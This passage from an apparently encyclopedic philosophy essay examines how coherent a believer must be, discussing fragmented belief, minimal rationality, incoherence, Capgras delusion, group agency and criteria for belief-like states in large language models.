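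The experiment doesn't show that anyone held contradictory beliefs, since distracted readers may have misremembered which statements were false. But if people accept whatever they understand without checking it against what they already believe, they will accumulate contradictions. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, propose an explanation for why these contradictions last. They think people keep beliefs in many separate stores, each activated by different situations, and check for consistency only within a store. They reject the picture of a single web in which all of a person's beliefs guide action together. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, doubts that talk of such fragments describes anything psychological.

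Porot and Mandelbaum therefore expect a lot of inconsistency, but they still rely on inference to identify beliefs. They argue that the distracted readers not only took in the false statements but also used them as premises. For example, a reader who accepted that a robber had a gun, and thought that armed robbers deserve longer sentences, would recommend a longer sentence. If the statement about the gun had stayed in memory without affecting any conclusion, the experiment would not have shown that anyone believed it.

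Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also replace Fodor's commonsense generalisations with those psychologists discover about how people acquire, store and change beliefs. On their theory, a relation to an inner representation is a belief because it obeys these generalisations, so how coherent a believer must be is an empirical question. Helton likewise thinks the claims that beliefs are inferentially promiscuous and rationally coherent could help us find beliefs and still turn out to be false. In the same way, we might use the description "the man drinking champagne in the corner" to pick out someone who is really a woman drinking vodka.

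This seems right about individual claims, but we could not give them all up at once. If scientists found states that led to no conclusions and guided no actions, they would have no reason to call those states beliefs. Relying on human psychology also creates a problem. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note, a system whose insides work very differently from ours might then have no beliefs, however sensibly it reasons.

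### Four conditions for an inner state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements that an inner state of a large language model must meet to count as belief-like. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. A large language model is a program trained to predict text, and if it is a mind, it is a different kind from ours. Researchers look for beliefs in it with a probe, a separate program that uses the numbers the model computes while processing a sentence to estimate whether the model takes the sentence to be true.

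The first requirement is accuracy. The probe's readings should be mostly correct on questions where the model ought to know the answer, such as whether Paris is in France, but the requirement doesn't cover contested questions such as whether we have free will. Herrmann and Levinstein want true beliefs to help explain why the model succeeds at its tasks, and they compare this requirement to Davidson's principle of charity.

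Coherence requires the probe's readings to be consistent, or nearly so, and degrees of confidence to come close to obeying the axioms of probability. The probe should also give the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It must work for combinations of sentences too, so if it can read the model's opinions about Paris and about Proust, it should also read the model's opinion of a sentence that mentions both.

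Uniformity requires the same method of reading inner states to work across different subjects, such as cities and numbers. An inner state is less uniform if it encodes truth differently for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, and accept that a model that tracked truth in a more piecemeal way would still have beliefs in some sense.

Finally, the model must use the state as a belief when it produces text. Suppose someone wants to stay dry, and a model advises them to take an umbrella. Researchers could alter the inner state that seems to represent the claim that umbrellas keep people dry, so that it represents the claim as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was using the state. The more consistently its answers change in such ways, the better it meets the requirement.

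This last requirement covers much of what Fodor wanted from causal powers and commonsense generalisations. The coherence requirement demands consistency more directly, and it can be understood as a test of the probe or as a condition on belief. If a probe gives contradictory readings, the model may have contradictory beliefs, or the probe may be measuring something else. Checking for coherence is a sensible way to test a probe, since Herrmann and Levinstein had found that earlier probes gave unreliable readings for sentences with negations. Coherence is less convincing as a strict condition on belief. A perfect probe of Lewis's brain would have correctly reported three inconsistent beliefs about Princeton. Herrmann and Levinstein can allow for this, since they note that people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either.

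Coherence also doesn't show that a probe has found beliefs, because a probe that detected what most Westerners believe might give largely coherent readings too. To find out whether the model itself believes these things, researchers would have to see how it uses the state the probe is reading.

### Three sentences about Princeton

A representationalist like Fodor would say that Lewis believed all three claims about Princeton. He had stored a representation of each, and each could combine with his other beliefs to produce conclusions and guide his walks. Bendaña and Mandelbaum would presumably add that he kept his beliefs about the street and the railway in different stores. He failed to draw a conclusion that needed both, but on this view that is a small exception to the generalisations that were true of him.

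Whether the imagined Lewis has conflicting beliefs about streets depends on how his disorder arises. Suppose he has stored two sentences giving opposite directions for every street, and his brain retrieves one of them at random at each corner. Whichever it retrieves, he draws sensible conclusions from it and turns the way that would take him home if it were true. Each belief guides him only about half the time it is relevant, but Fodor could treat the failures of retrieval as interference, much like ordinary forgetting. Lewis would then have plenty of beliefs about streets, half of them false. Now suppose that the same sentences are in his head but never affect what he concludes or which way he turns. Then they are not beliefs, even if he takes exactly the same walk around Princeton.

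## Is there a minimum every believer must meet?

If nothing stored in the imagined Lewis's head affected where he turned or what he concluded, he would have no beliefs about the streets of Princeton under any of the three theories, though the reasons would differ. So perhaps every believer must meet some minimum of coherence, and we can state it without first deciding what a belief is.

### Some inferences, but not all

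*Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak 1981) argues for such a minimum by ruling out the alternatives. The first alternative is that believing something requires no rationality, only a willingness to affirm it. A man could then believe that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that he lives just below the dam. He could also want very much to stay alive, yet never conclude that he should leave. From his beliefs, we could predict which sentences he would agree to, but nothing else about what he would do.

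A believer doesn't have to draw every conclusion that would be useful to him. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Many mathematicians spent their lives wanting to know whether it follows from the axioms of number theory and died without finding out, but nobody doubts that they accepted the axioms.

Cherniak concludes that a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful given what he believes and wants. He must also attempt some of the actions that seem appropriate and eliminate some of the inconsistencies in his beliefs. The inferences have to seem useful because someone who only inferred "it is raining and it is raining" from "it is raining" would be no better off than the man below the dam. A believer must also avoid doing too many things that make no sense given his beliefs, because a creature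 that moved at random would sooner or later do some of the things appropriate to any set of beliefs.

This argument assumes that attributing beliefs to someone should help us predict what he does. A representationalist could reply that such an attribution might be true even if it didn't help us predict anything. But Fodor also required beliefs to lead to conclusions and actions, so he could accept the minimum without accepting this argument for it.

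### The cost of checking everything

One possible minimum is that believers keep their beliefs consistent, even if they miss some of the conclusions that follow from them. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, calculated how large a truth table a believer would need to check for consistency. A truth table has one line for each possible combination of truth and falsity among a set of independent propositions. Beliefs built from those propositions with words like "and", "or" and "not" are consistent if they all come out true on at least one line. The table needs two lines for one proposition, four for two, and 2ⁿ for *n*.

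Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, which allows about 3 × 10²³ lines a second. He lets it run for 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds. In that time it could check:

3 × 10²³ × 6.3 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁴¹ lines

The table for 138 propositions has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, so the computer would not finish it. It could just finish the table for 137. Astronomers now think the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, but using that figure lowers the limit only to 136.

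These numbers partly reflect how inefficient truth tables are. If the 138 propositions fell into 23 groups of six, and no belief linked propositions in different groups, we could check each group with a 64-line table, or 1,472 lines in all. Computer programs that exploit this kind of structure can handle much larger sets, but nobody has found a method that is quick for every set. Cherniak points out that when beliefs also involve "all" and "some", by a theorem of Alonzo Church's, no mechanical procedure can always determine whether a conclusion follows from given premises.

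A creature could be consistent without checking, by luck or by believing very little, but no finite creature can guarantee that it will find and remove every inconsistency. It would be foolish to try, since a person who stopped to check all her beliefs before leaving a burning house would not get out. Cherniak therefore distinguishes what a believer must infer in order to have beliefs from what she ought to infer. She ought to make all the inferences that are both useful and feasible for her. If she forgets to make one of them, she has reasoned badly, but she still has her beliefs.

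### How much is "some"?

Dennett asked what could justify setting the standard of rationality at any particular point below perfection. Cherniak answers that psychology can help to set it. We know roughly which inferences people find easy, and we expect them to make those more often. We also know that people can think about only a few of their beliefs at a time. If a trumpeter is thinking both that playing will annoy the landlord and that she is playing, it would be very strange if she couldn't conclude that she is annoying the landlord. But if she learned last year that playing annoys him and hasn't thought about it since, the same failure is ordinary forgetfulness. So the requirement is stricter for beliefs that a person is considering together than for beliefs stored in memory.

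This still leaves the minimum vague. Cherniak thinks vagueness does little harm, because we can warn someone not to sit on a fragile antique chair without knowing exactly what weight would break it.

Requiring every believer to make all the easiest inferences would be more precise but too demanding, because long proofs consist of easy steps. A believer who had to take every easy step from her beliefs, and then every easy step from the results, would have to believe everything she could prove. In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek considers Joe, who thinks that a box contains thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs each but hasn't worked out that it contains 156 eggs. The steps in the multiplication are all easy, but Joe can be perfectly reasonable without having taken them.

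"Some" avoids this problem if we understand it in terms of probability. Suppose someone takes each easy step 99% of the time, and whether she takes one step doesn't affect whether she takes the next. She will complete a 300-step proof only about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So she can be very reliable in short proofs and still fail to complete most long ones.

Hoek avoids it in a different way. He looks for inferences that take no effort, such as going from "tigers and zebras are striped" to "tigers are striped". However often someone repeats this kind of inference, it only yields parts of what they already believed. He then treats beliefs as answers to questions, and connects them through their questions rather than through everything they entail. He claims that this gives a sharp boundary between minimal rationality and irrationality. Even if it does, someone who falls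 on the irrational side may still have beliefs. If a tired man briefly failed to see that tigers are striped, we would have no reason to say that he had stopped believing things about zebras.

It is harder to say whether the same inferences must be easy for everyone. According to Evnine (2001), in *The Universality of Logic*, Cherniak's 1986 book allows that a creature could be good at advanced logic but unable to infer "A" from "A and B". Evnine disagrees, arguing, for example, that any creature able to grasp a theory needs a concept of conjunction that obeys the usual rules. He presents his conclusion as conditional, because someone could deny that a rational creature must be able to grasp theories, and dogs probably can't. But Cherniak's logician is hard to make sense of even without Evnine's argument. If she never inferred that it was cold from what we took to be her belief that it was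 cold and wet, it is unclear why we should think she believed that it was cold *and* wet. Davidson's argument from content gives good reason to think that a few simple inferences belong to the minimum for anyone who has thoughts of that form.

### Conflicts in full view

A believer who makes only some inferences will have inconsistencies she hasn't noticed. In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip considers what happens when she is aware of having the conflicting attitudes. He holds that a set of attitudes is incoherent if and only if it is part of what it is to have those attitudes that anyone who has them all is disposed, under "full transparency", to give up at least one. Full transparency means that the person knows and consciously believes that she has the attitudes, without self-deception or mental compartments separating them. She doesn't have to recognise that they conflict.

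In one of Worsnip's examples, you intend to tell your friend that her partner is cheating on her. You know that today is your last chance and that you can do it only by phoning her. Yet you don't intend to phone, because you dread the conversation and keep your mind on other things. This is a familiar failure. But suppose you announced, "I intend to tell her, I can do it only by phoning her today, and I have no intention of phoning her." Your friends would think that you were joking, or that you merely wished she knew. Worsnip thinks that a state you could remain in while calmly admitting all this would not be an intention.

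He treats circular preferences the same way. A philosopher can prefer writing to volunteering, volunteering to watching television, and television to writing, as long as he compares them two at a time. If he considered all three together and felt no pressure to change anything, he would have several competing desires rather than real preferences about what to do all things considered.

On this account, even a very inconsistent person can have beliefs. Suppose a woman has a thousand pairs of contradictory beliefs, and is disposed to drop one belief from a pair whenever both come to mind. If both rarely come to mind together, she may have the disposition the account requires and still keep most of her contradictions for life.

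Lewis's beliefs about Princeton seem to fit this account well, since he gave two of them up when he put all three together. But they also show that beliefs can be inconsistent without being incoherent in Worsnip's sense. Seeing that the three beliefs conflict takes a little geometry, and someone who was bad at angles might know that he had all three and feel no pressure to give any of them up. The beliefs are then not incoherent, because not everyone who had them in view would be disposed to change them. They would become incoherent if he also believed that they couldn't all be true. Worsnip can accept this, since he leaves open whether logical consistency is a genuine requirement of coherence. For our purposes it is an advantage, because a believer shouldn't have to repair conflicts that she isn't clever enough to detect.

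A more serious difficulty is that dialetheists, philosophers who think that some contradictions are true, knowingly accept them. A dialetheist might believe that the sentence "This sentence is false" is true, and also that it isn't. Worsnip finds it hard to understand what it would mean to hold both beliefs while fully aware of them, though he grants that a dialetheist can believe the general claim that there are true contradictions. He adds that anyone who finds both beliefs intelligible will probably not think they are incoherent, in which case the pair is no counterexample. This reply would protect his account from almost any example, so we need an independent way to tell whether the dialetheist has both beliefs. The obvious way is to see whether she uses each in her reasoning, which brings us back to something like Cherniak's condition.

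*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) raises a different objection. People usually revise conflicting beliefs because they realise that the beliefs conflict. If incoherence explains the disposition to revise, incoherence can't consist in that disposition. The paper proposes instead that a set of attitudes is coherent if there is a possible world in which all of them are satisfied and the person still has exactly those attitudes. It also reports that Worsnip uses the disposition only as a test for incoherence in his 2021 book. The objection seems right, but it concerns the definition of incoherence. The question here is whether every believer must have the disposition to revise, and the paper agrees with Worsnip that this disposition is part of having the attitudes.

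Full transparency requires beliefs about one's own mind, which a gray jay presumably can't have, so it seems too demanding a minimum for every believer. A minimum that applies to animals would have to be simpler, such as requiring a creature to change its attitudes when two of them push it toward conflicting actions at the same time. The dog that stops barking at the oak when it sees the cat in the next garden meets this requirement.

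### Could anyone be incoherent?

Some philosophers think that believers are never incoherent in certain ways, even when they aren't paying attention. Stephen Finlay argued in 2009 that nobody can intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it without intending the means. Worsnip says that Hurley and Jonathan Adler were tempted by a similar claim about belief, that nobody can believe something while believing that they lack adequate evidence for it.

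People who hold such a view have to redescribe the apparent cases. They could say that you never intended to tell your friend about her partner and only wished that you would, or that you intended to but gave up the intention when you started to dread the call. Sometimes one of these descriptions is the best. For example, if you had never done anything about telling her, we might well doubt that you ever meant to.

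But other evidence can count against redescribing a case. Suppose you had cancelled a trip to be with her after she found out, and had spent the morning planning what to say. Then we would need the intention to explain what you did, even if you managed never to think about the phone. Worsnip gives the example of Fabian, who considers himself extremely attractive to women. Fabian knows that men like him tend to overestimate their appeal, and the women he approaches often ask him to leave them alone. When he reflects on this, he is inclined to admit that his evidence is poor, so he goes for a drive in his sports car with the music turned up until he stops thinking about it. He then behaves as confidently as before. If we said that he had no belief about his appeal, or no view about his evidence, we could not explain both the confidence and the drive.

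The impossibility view is therefore too strong, and Worsnip's explanation of its appeal is plausible. Incoherence is hard to understand when we imagine a person fully aware of it, so it is easy to conclude that it can't happen at all. He also allows that some kinds of incoherence can survive full awareness. A smoker can think clearly that she ought to stop and still not intend to. Worsnip says that her disposition to reconcile the two is weak enough for something else to block it, and that her attitudes are less incoherent than yours would be if you made the announcement about your friend.

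### The man in the kitchen

Delusions are a harder test, because the person's attitudes can conflict openly and for years. In Capgras delusion, a patient insists that a double has replaced someone close to them. A hypothetical patient, Irene, might agree that the man in her kitchen looks and sounds exactly like her husband but say that he is an impostor. On one common explanation, illness or brain damage has taken away the feeling of familiarity she used to have when she saw his face. If she were right, she would have urgent reasons to call the police and search for her husband. Some patients do act on the delusion, and a few have attacked the supposed impostor, but others do very little about it and still have breakfast with him.

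Lisa Bortolotti argued in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009) that delusions are a reason to stop treating rationality as a condition for belief. Delusions often fit badly with the patient's other beliefs, persist despite overwhelming evidence against them and fail to guide action. Ordinary superstitions and prejudices often have the same faults, though usually to a lesser degree, and hardly anyone denies that they are beliefs. Bortolotti therefore thinks these faults don't disqualify delusions from being beliefs either.

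This is a strong argument against requiring each belief to fit well with the rest of a person's mind, but a much weaker one against Cherniak's minimum. Irene draws some of the obvious conclusions from her belief, such as that the man is lying when he calls himself her husband and that her real husband must be somewhere else. She also has many ordinary beliefs about kitchens, breakfast and marriage. Her case suggests that one belief can be poorly connected to the others, but to show that a mind needs no coherence, we would have to imagine a patient whose every attitude was as isolated as this one.

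Some philosophers reply that delusions are not beliefs. Gregory Currie suggested that patients mistake something they imagine for something they believe. That would explain why Irene makes the man breakfast, but it is less convincing for patients who barricade their bedroom doors. On Schwitzgebel's account, the answer can vary by patient, and someone who talks about an impostor but otherwise treats him as her husband is in between believing and not believing. This seems the better reply for the mildest cases, where the delusion affects little besides what the patient says. If it affected nothing else, it would be like the beliefs Cherniak imagined at the start, which consist only in a willingness to affirm them.

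A third reply is that patients still have the capacity to respond to evidence, but something interferes with it. Irene might have the capacity for rational updating that Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, requires of believers, even if she has never changed her mind about the man in the kitchen. Perhaps the strangeness she feels whenever she looks at him outweighs everything her doctors tell her. We would have evidence for this if her conviction weakened when the feeling faded, or when a therapist helped her consider other explanations for it. Without such evidence, the reply would be as hard to test as Cohen's claim that every mistake in reasoning is a slip.

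### If she could not change her mind

What if Irene really had lost the capacity? Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, concludes that she would have no belief that the man was an impostor. She argues as follows:

1. Anyone who believes something and has strong, undefeated evidence against it has a rational obligation to revise the belief.
2. Anyone who has a rational obligation to revise a mental state is able to revise it, with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
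3. So anyone who believes something and has such evidence against it is able to revise the belief.

Helton cites findings that people moderate their opinions when someone encourages them to consider contrary evidence, which suggests that they can revise their beliefs even when they don't. She also notes that someone who can revise any one belief may not be able to revise them all at once, just as someone who can swim a mile and play the clarinet can't do both together. The woman with a thousand contradictions could therefore meet this condition for each of her beliefs.

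Helton's condition differs from Worsnip's because Irene could respond to evidence against her belief either by giving it up or by adjusting her other beliefs. When her doctors show her the man's fingerprints, she might decide that they are part of the plot. She would then be repairing conflicts very efficiently, and her beliefs might fit together better than most people's. She could satisfy Worsnip's requirement and still fail Helton's if nothing could make her give up the idea that the man was an impostor.

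One of Helton's own replies to critics creates a difficulty for her. She considers a parallel argument that if people ought to form beliefs in response to good evidence, and "ought" implies "can", then they must be able to do so. But if Mandelbaum is right that people automatically believe whatever they entertain, perhaps they can't, and it would follow that nobody has any beliefs. Helton denies that there is any such obligation. She argues that a genuine norm of belief could not imply that people have few or no beliefs. Someone who is sure that delusions are beliefs could use the same strategy against her first step. She can fairly answer that excluding a few delusions is much easier to accept than excluding nearly every belief. But then the obligation to revise depends partly on which states we were already willing to count as beliefs.

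One could also say that people who can't revise a belief have no obligation to revise it, but that it is still a belief. Borrowing a book normally creates an obligation to return it. If a fire destroys the book, the borrower can no longer return it and perhaps no longer has to, but she still borrowed it. Similarly, a brain injury might free Irene from the obligation to revise her belief, even though it is still a belief.

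Helton accepts that her view excludes some states that people sincerely endorse, act on and use in a wide range of inferences. This is hard to accept in Irene's case. Suppose she changes the locks, reports her husband missing and asks his sister when she last saw him. When her husband comes home, he can't get in. Irene seems to have locked him out because she believes he is an impostor, but on Helton's view she doesn't believe this, because she can't change her mind about it.

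## Can a mind be coherent only in parts?

Cherniak allowed that people like Irene have beliefs by lowering the standard a believer must meet. We could instead keep the standard as high as Savage's and apply it to one part of a mind at a time. Someone with conflicting beliefs would then have several sets of beliefs, each fully coherent, and would act on different sets on different occasions. Philosophers call this division fragmentation.

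### Dividing up the beliefs

Lewis was inclined to think that each of his own fragments was closed under classical logic. One fragment contained the beliefs that Nassau Street ran within 20 degrees of east-west and that the railway ran within 20 degrees of the street, so it also contained the belief that the railway ran within 40 degrees of east-west. The other contained the belief that the railway ran roughly north-south. So he had incompatible beliefs about the railway, but neither fragment contained a contradiction.

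Lewis counted himself as believing whatever was true according to at least one fragment. He noted that we could instead count only what is true according to every fragment. By that rule, he would have believed that the street and the railway were parallel, but not that the street ran east-west.

Egan (2021) argues in *Fragmented Models of Belief* that attributing a single inconsistent set of beliefs to Lewis would not explain what he does. Egan imagines that when someone on Nassau Street asks Lewis which way is north, he points at right angles to the street, but on the train he points along the tracks. He doesn't give up on finding his way or start reading about exotic geometries. Each half of his behaviour makes sense given one possible map, but we have no clear idea how a person would act on the belief that Princeton is laid out in an impossible way.

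Stalnaker needed fragmentation because, on his theory of content, a single belief state can't contain a contradiction. He thought his account of belief allowed a person's dispositions at one time to come from several belief states. In Egan's version of one of Stalnaker's cases, Ron plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. One belief state guides his moves and another guides his advice. Since both are active at once, we can't distinguish them just by when or where he uses them.

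Davidson divided the mind to explain how people can act against their own better judgement. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), he adapts a case from Freud. A man trips on a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip on it. On the tram home, he worries that the branch is sticking out of the hedge, so he goes back and returns it to the path. Davidson supposes that the man had judged, all things considered, that going back wasn't worth the trouble. His worry was a reason to go back, though he judged it insufficient. The worry also caused him to ignore his principle of acting on his best judgement, though it was not a reason to ignore that principle.

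One person's mental state often causes another person to act without being that person's reason for acting. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, my wish causes you to come in, but your reason for coming is the flower. Davidson concluded that one mental state can affect another in this way within a single person only if that person's mind is divided into overlapping parts. The attitudes within each part mostly fit together.

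Egan thinks there are good reasons to expect minds to be divided. People form some beliefs automatically, by methods that sometimes go wrong. Suppose a woman in Madrid glimpses a man who looks like her brother and immediately believes it is him. If this belief affected everything else she thought, she would have to conclude that he had flown to Spain and lied about being at work. Keeping the belief separate limits the damage while she takes a second look. Division also saves effort, since a driver in Baltimore doesn't need to consult what she knows about the streets of New Brunswick.

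### Beliefs for a task

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use an access table to describe a divided mind. Each row pairs a kind of choice a person might face with the information she can immediately use to make it. Their main example is Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. He says at once that she is the person in apartment 23-H when we ask how he knows her, but he can't answer when we ask who lives in 23-H.

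*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) gives each row its own credences and applies the rule of maximising expected utility to them. We can work through Jack's case with invented numbers. Suppose a quiz pays him £10 for a right answer, charges him £2 for a wrong one, and always lets him pass. When he hears Beatrice's name, his credence that she lives in 23-H is 0.95. When he hears only the apartment number, 20 names seem equally likely to him, so his credence in each is 0.05.

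| Question | Credence that Beatrice lives in 23-H | Expected gain from giving the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where does Beatrice Ogden live? | 0.95 | 0.95 × £10 − 0.05 × £2 = £9.40 |
| Who lives in 23-H? | 0.05 | 0.05 × £10 − 0.95 × £2 = −£1.40 |

Jack answers the first question and passes on the second, and he maximises expected utility both times. No single credence would explain this, because with one credence for both questions he would answer both or pass on both. If his credence that Beatrice lives in 23-H is *c*, saying so is worthwhile only if 10*c* − 2(1 − *c*) is above 0, so *c* must be above ⅙.

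Elga and Rayo object to the suggestion that Jack has no belief about 23-H until someone mentions Beatrice. They argue that something in his mind beforehand must explain why he answers one question so easily and not the other, and that a description of his mind should include it. It is also not always enough to say that a divided person believes two opposite things. They describe a witness who picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. A second witness does the reverse. Both seem to believe that the culprit had a beard and that he didn't, but the witnesses' access tables differ because the same two entries appear in opposite rows.

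Elga and Rayo borrow Schwitzgebel's idea of a cluster of dispositions, and attribute a belief to someone if her table predicts enough of them. They don't adopt Lewis's rule that a person believes whatever is in at least one of her fragments. On Elga and Rayo's test, Jack may well believe that Beatrice lives in 23-H, since he could deliver a letter to her, even though he couldn't greet her by name through the door.

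A person who is coherent in every row can still lose money to a Dutch book. On Nassau Street, Lewis might pay 90 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the railway runs closer to east-west than to north-south. Beside the railway, he might sell the same bet for 10 cents. He would lose 80 cents whichever way the railway ran. Under the model, we can therefore call Lewis irrational even though his credences in each row obey the axioms of probability.

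### A fragment for every action

The main objection is that fragmentation makes coherence too easy. Take the imagined Lewis, who sets off in a new direction each time he wants to go home. We could give him one fragment for nine o'clock on Monday, in which his house is to the left, and another for ten o'clock, in which it is to the right. Every turn he takes is then rational according to some coherent fragment. The coherence requirement would no longer exclude anyone, as happens when we redescribe the outcomes of choices. Elga and Rayo recognise this danger, as does Egan, who says there should be some pattern of behaviour that would make it wrong to interpret a subject as guided by beliefs and desires.

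Norby argues that fragments explain nothing even in ordinary cases. His example is Magellan, who believes that Apple Street runs north-south, that Banana Street runs east-west and that the two streets are parallel. The first two beliefs guide him on some occasions and the third on others. A defender of fragments might propose a law that if you believe something, you will act as if it were true whenever the fragment containing it is active. Norby replies that a fragment is active only in the sense that it guides what you do, so the law amounts to the claim that you will act as if something were true whenever you act as if it were true.

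We could improve the law by specifying which circumstances activate each belief. Norby replies that the circumstances alone would then provide the explanation. *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* makes a similar complaint about representationalist versions, arguing that their explanation comes from a person's access to stored beliefs, not from any division among those beliefs.

A more modest claim is that anyone who believes something will, in some circumstances, act as if it were true. But this doesn't distinguish beliefs from other states. Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know his tooth isn't gold, but I go along with your description to keep the conversation moving. I act as if his tooth were gold without believing it.

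Norby is right that a fragment containing only one belief would explain nothing, but a fragment with several beliefs can support predictions. If Magellan gives directions that depend on Apple Street running north-south, we can predict that he will also treat Banana Street as running east-west if it comes up in the same conversation. This prediction isn't trivial, because it could turn out to be wrong. We can also distinguish my politeness about the gold tooth from a belief, because if a police officer interrupted us and asked me to describe the thief, I would not say that he had a gold tooth.

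This reply works only if beliefs become active in groups, and Norby gives evidence that they often don't. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of what she knows about octopuses but not what she knows about spiders, although psychologists think the same memory system stores both. She might therefore believe that all eight-legged creatures are arachnids, that octopuses have eight legs, and that octopuses aren't arachnids, and never notice the contradiction. If every belief had its own cues, each would be its own fragment, and we could infer nothing about the others from the activity of one.

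### What could limit the fragments

Allowing only a few fragments isn't enough of a limit, because even two can fit any series of choices. Suppose Nadia has one profile that favours cheap lunches and another that favours expensive ones, and the canteen offers one of each every day. Whichever dish she takes, one of the profiles favours it. If we can tell which profile was active only from her choice, recording the active profile for 1,000 lunches takes 1,000 bits. That is as many as a list of her choices would take, and we still have to describe the profiles. But if she buys cheap lunches in the week before payday and expensive ones otherwise, a short rule replaces the 1,000 bits.

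The fragments must therefore last long enough to guide more than one action, and we must be able to tell which fragment is active without first seeing the mistake it is supposed to explain. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds on his blog that an interpretationist can posit fragments only if a change of belief would not explain the difference in behaviour equally well. Davidson's parts fail the second test because he draws a boundary wherever one mental state causes another without being a reason for it, so the boundary can't also explain why reason failed there.

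Elga and Rayo want the rows of an access table to be narrow enough to capture as many of a person's rational dispositions as possible, but broad enough to describe them systematically. They leave open what in the brain underlies the rows, so two aliens with very different internal workings could have the same information available for the same task. Bendaña and Mandelbaum instead look for actual divisions in memory. They propose that people store much of what they learn by the place where they learned it, and that returning there activates that information.

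Some of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence meets the test of independence. If a dog learns in one room that a bell means food, and then hears the bell many times without food in a second room, it stops salivating. When it returns to the first room, it salivates again. Such effects can survive 160 trials of unlearning, and they also occur in people. The experimenter knows which room the animal is in before it responds, and so can use the room to predict the response. It is less clear whether salivating shows that the dog has a belief, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum leave open whether animals and people acquire beliefs or mere associations in such experiments.

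Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert that more clearly involves beliefs. Participants read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that the room where the fire started had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and the next said that it hadn't. Later, 90% of those who had read the correction still referred to these materials, for example by blaming the toxic fumes on burning paint. Yet over 90% remembered the correction when asked about it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that people stored the false report in a fragment about the causes of the fire and the correction in another. This is possible, but they infer the division from the same answers it is meant to explain. Participants might instead have mentioned paint because they had no other explanation for the fumes.

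A person also has many fragments on this theory. She opens a new one for almost every new room or café, and subjects that matter to her can have their own. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also treat the passage of time as a change of setting. If any interval could count, we could explain every later inconsistency by positing a new fragment. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* describes the resulting dilemma, in which fragments threaten to be "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted".

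Lewis's own case fits the limits well. As Egan describes it, we can predict which map he will use from where he is, and the same map explains how he points, what he says and which way he walks. The students who read about Linda are much harder to explain this way. They saw "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" on the same page and compared them directly. To make each student coherent, we would need a separate fragment for each line of the question, and our only reason for separating them would be that the student made a mistake. So even if fragmentation explains how Lewis could meet a strict coherence requirement, it gives us no good reason to think the students did.

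If we divide a mind far enough, we may still find coherent believers, but the person we started with might not be one of them. Egan imagines cases in which it would be plausible to say that one agent controls a body by day and another by night. A language model might likewise be a separate agent in each conversation.

### Three judges

Coherent parts can also combine into an incoherent whole. Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant has broken a contract. Under the law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he did what it forbade.

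| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he do what it forbade? | Is he liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict the law that all three accept. In a 2002 paper, List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a group votes on connected questions like these, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. No such rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of verdicts whatever consistent views the members hold.

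*Group Agency* (2011) argues that a group has to deal with such conflicts to be an agent. An agent represents the world as being a certain way, wants it to be a certain way, and acts on both. The court's first two verdicts imply that it should order the defendant to pay, while the third implies that it shouldn't. If the court regularly left such conflicts in place, nobody could rely on its earlier rulings to predict its later ones or hold it to the reasons it had given.

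The judges could solve the problem by voting only on the first two questions and accepting the conclusion that follows. The court would then find the defendant liable, although two of its three members think he isn't. List and Pettit take such cases to show that a group's judgements can differ from those of most of its members. This is one of their reasons for treating some groups as agents in their own right.

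No judge accepts all three majority verdicts, just as no fragment of Lewis's mind contained all three of his beliefs about Princeton. But the court announces all three verdicts together, whereas only one fragment guided Lewis at a time, so what he did on each occasion made sense. The court would be more like Lewis if Judge 1 decided every case on Mondays and Judge 2 decided every case on Tuesdays. Each day's rulings would be consistent, but a defendant's verdict could depend on the day of his trial.

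May's students may have been more like the court. If they chose whichever partner was better in two of the three respects, as May proposed, each choice was in effect a majority vote across the three qualities, and three transitive rankings produced a cycle. The students still had desires, so one unresolved conflict shouldn't show that a court has no judgements. List and Pettit don't require agents to be perfectly rational either, and their requirement is more convincing for a group that never tries to resolve its conflicts.

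### Islands of rationality

Lewis revised his beliefs once he put his fragments together, but some animals might be unable to combine theirs. In *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons* (2003), Hurley argues that animals can nonetheless act for reasons within "islands of practical rationality". An animal might have a reason to do something in one kind of situation but be unable to apply the same reasoning in another.

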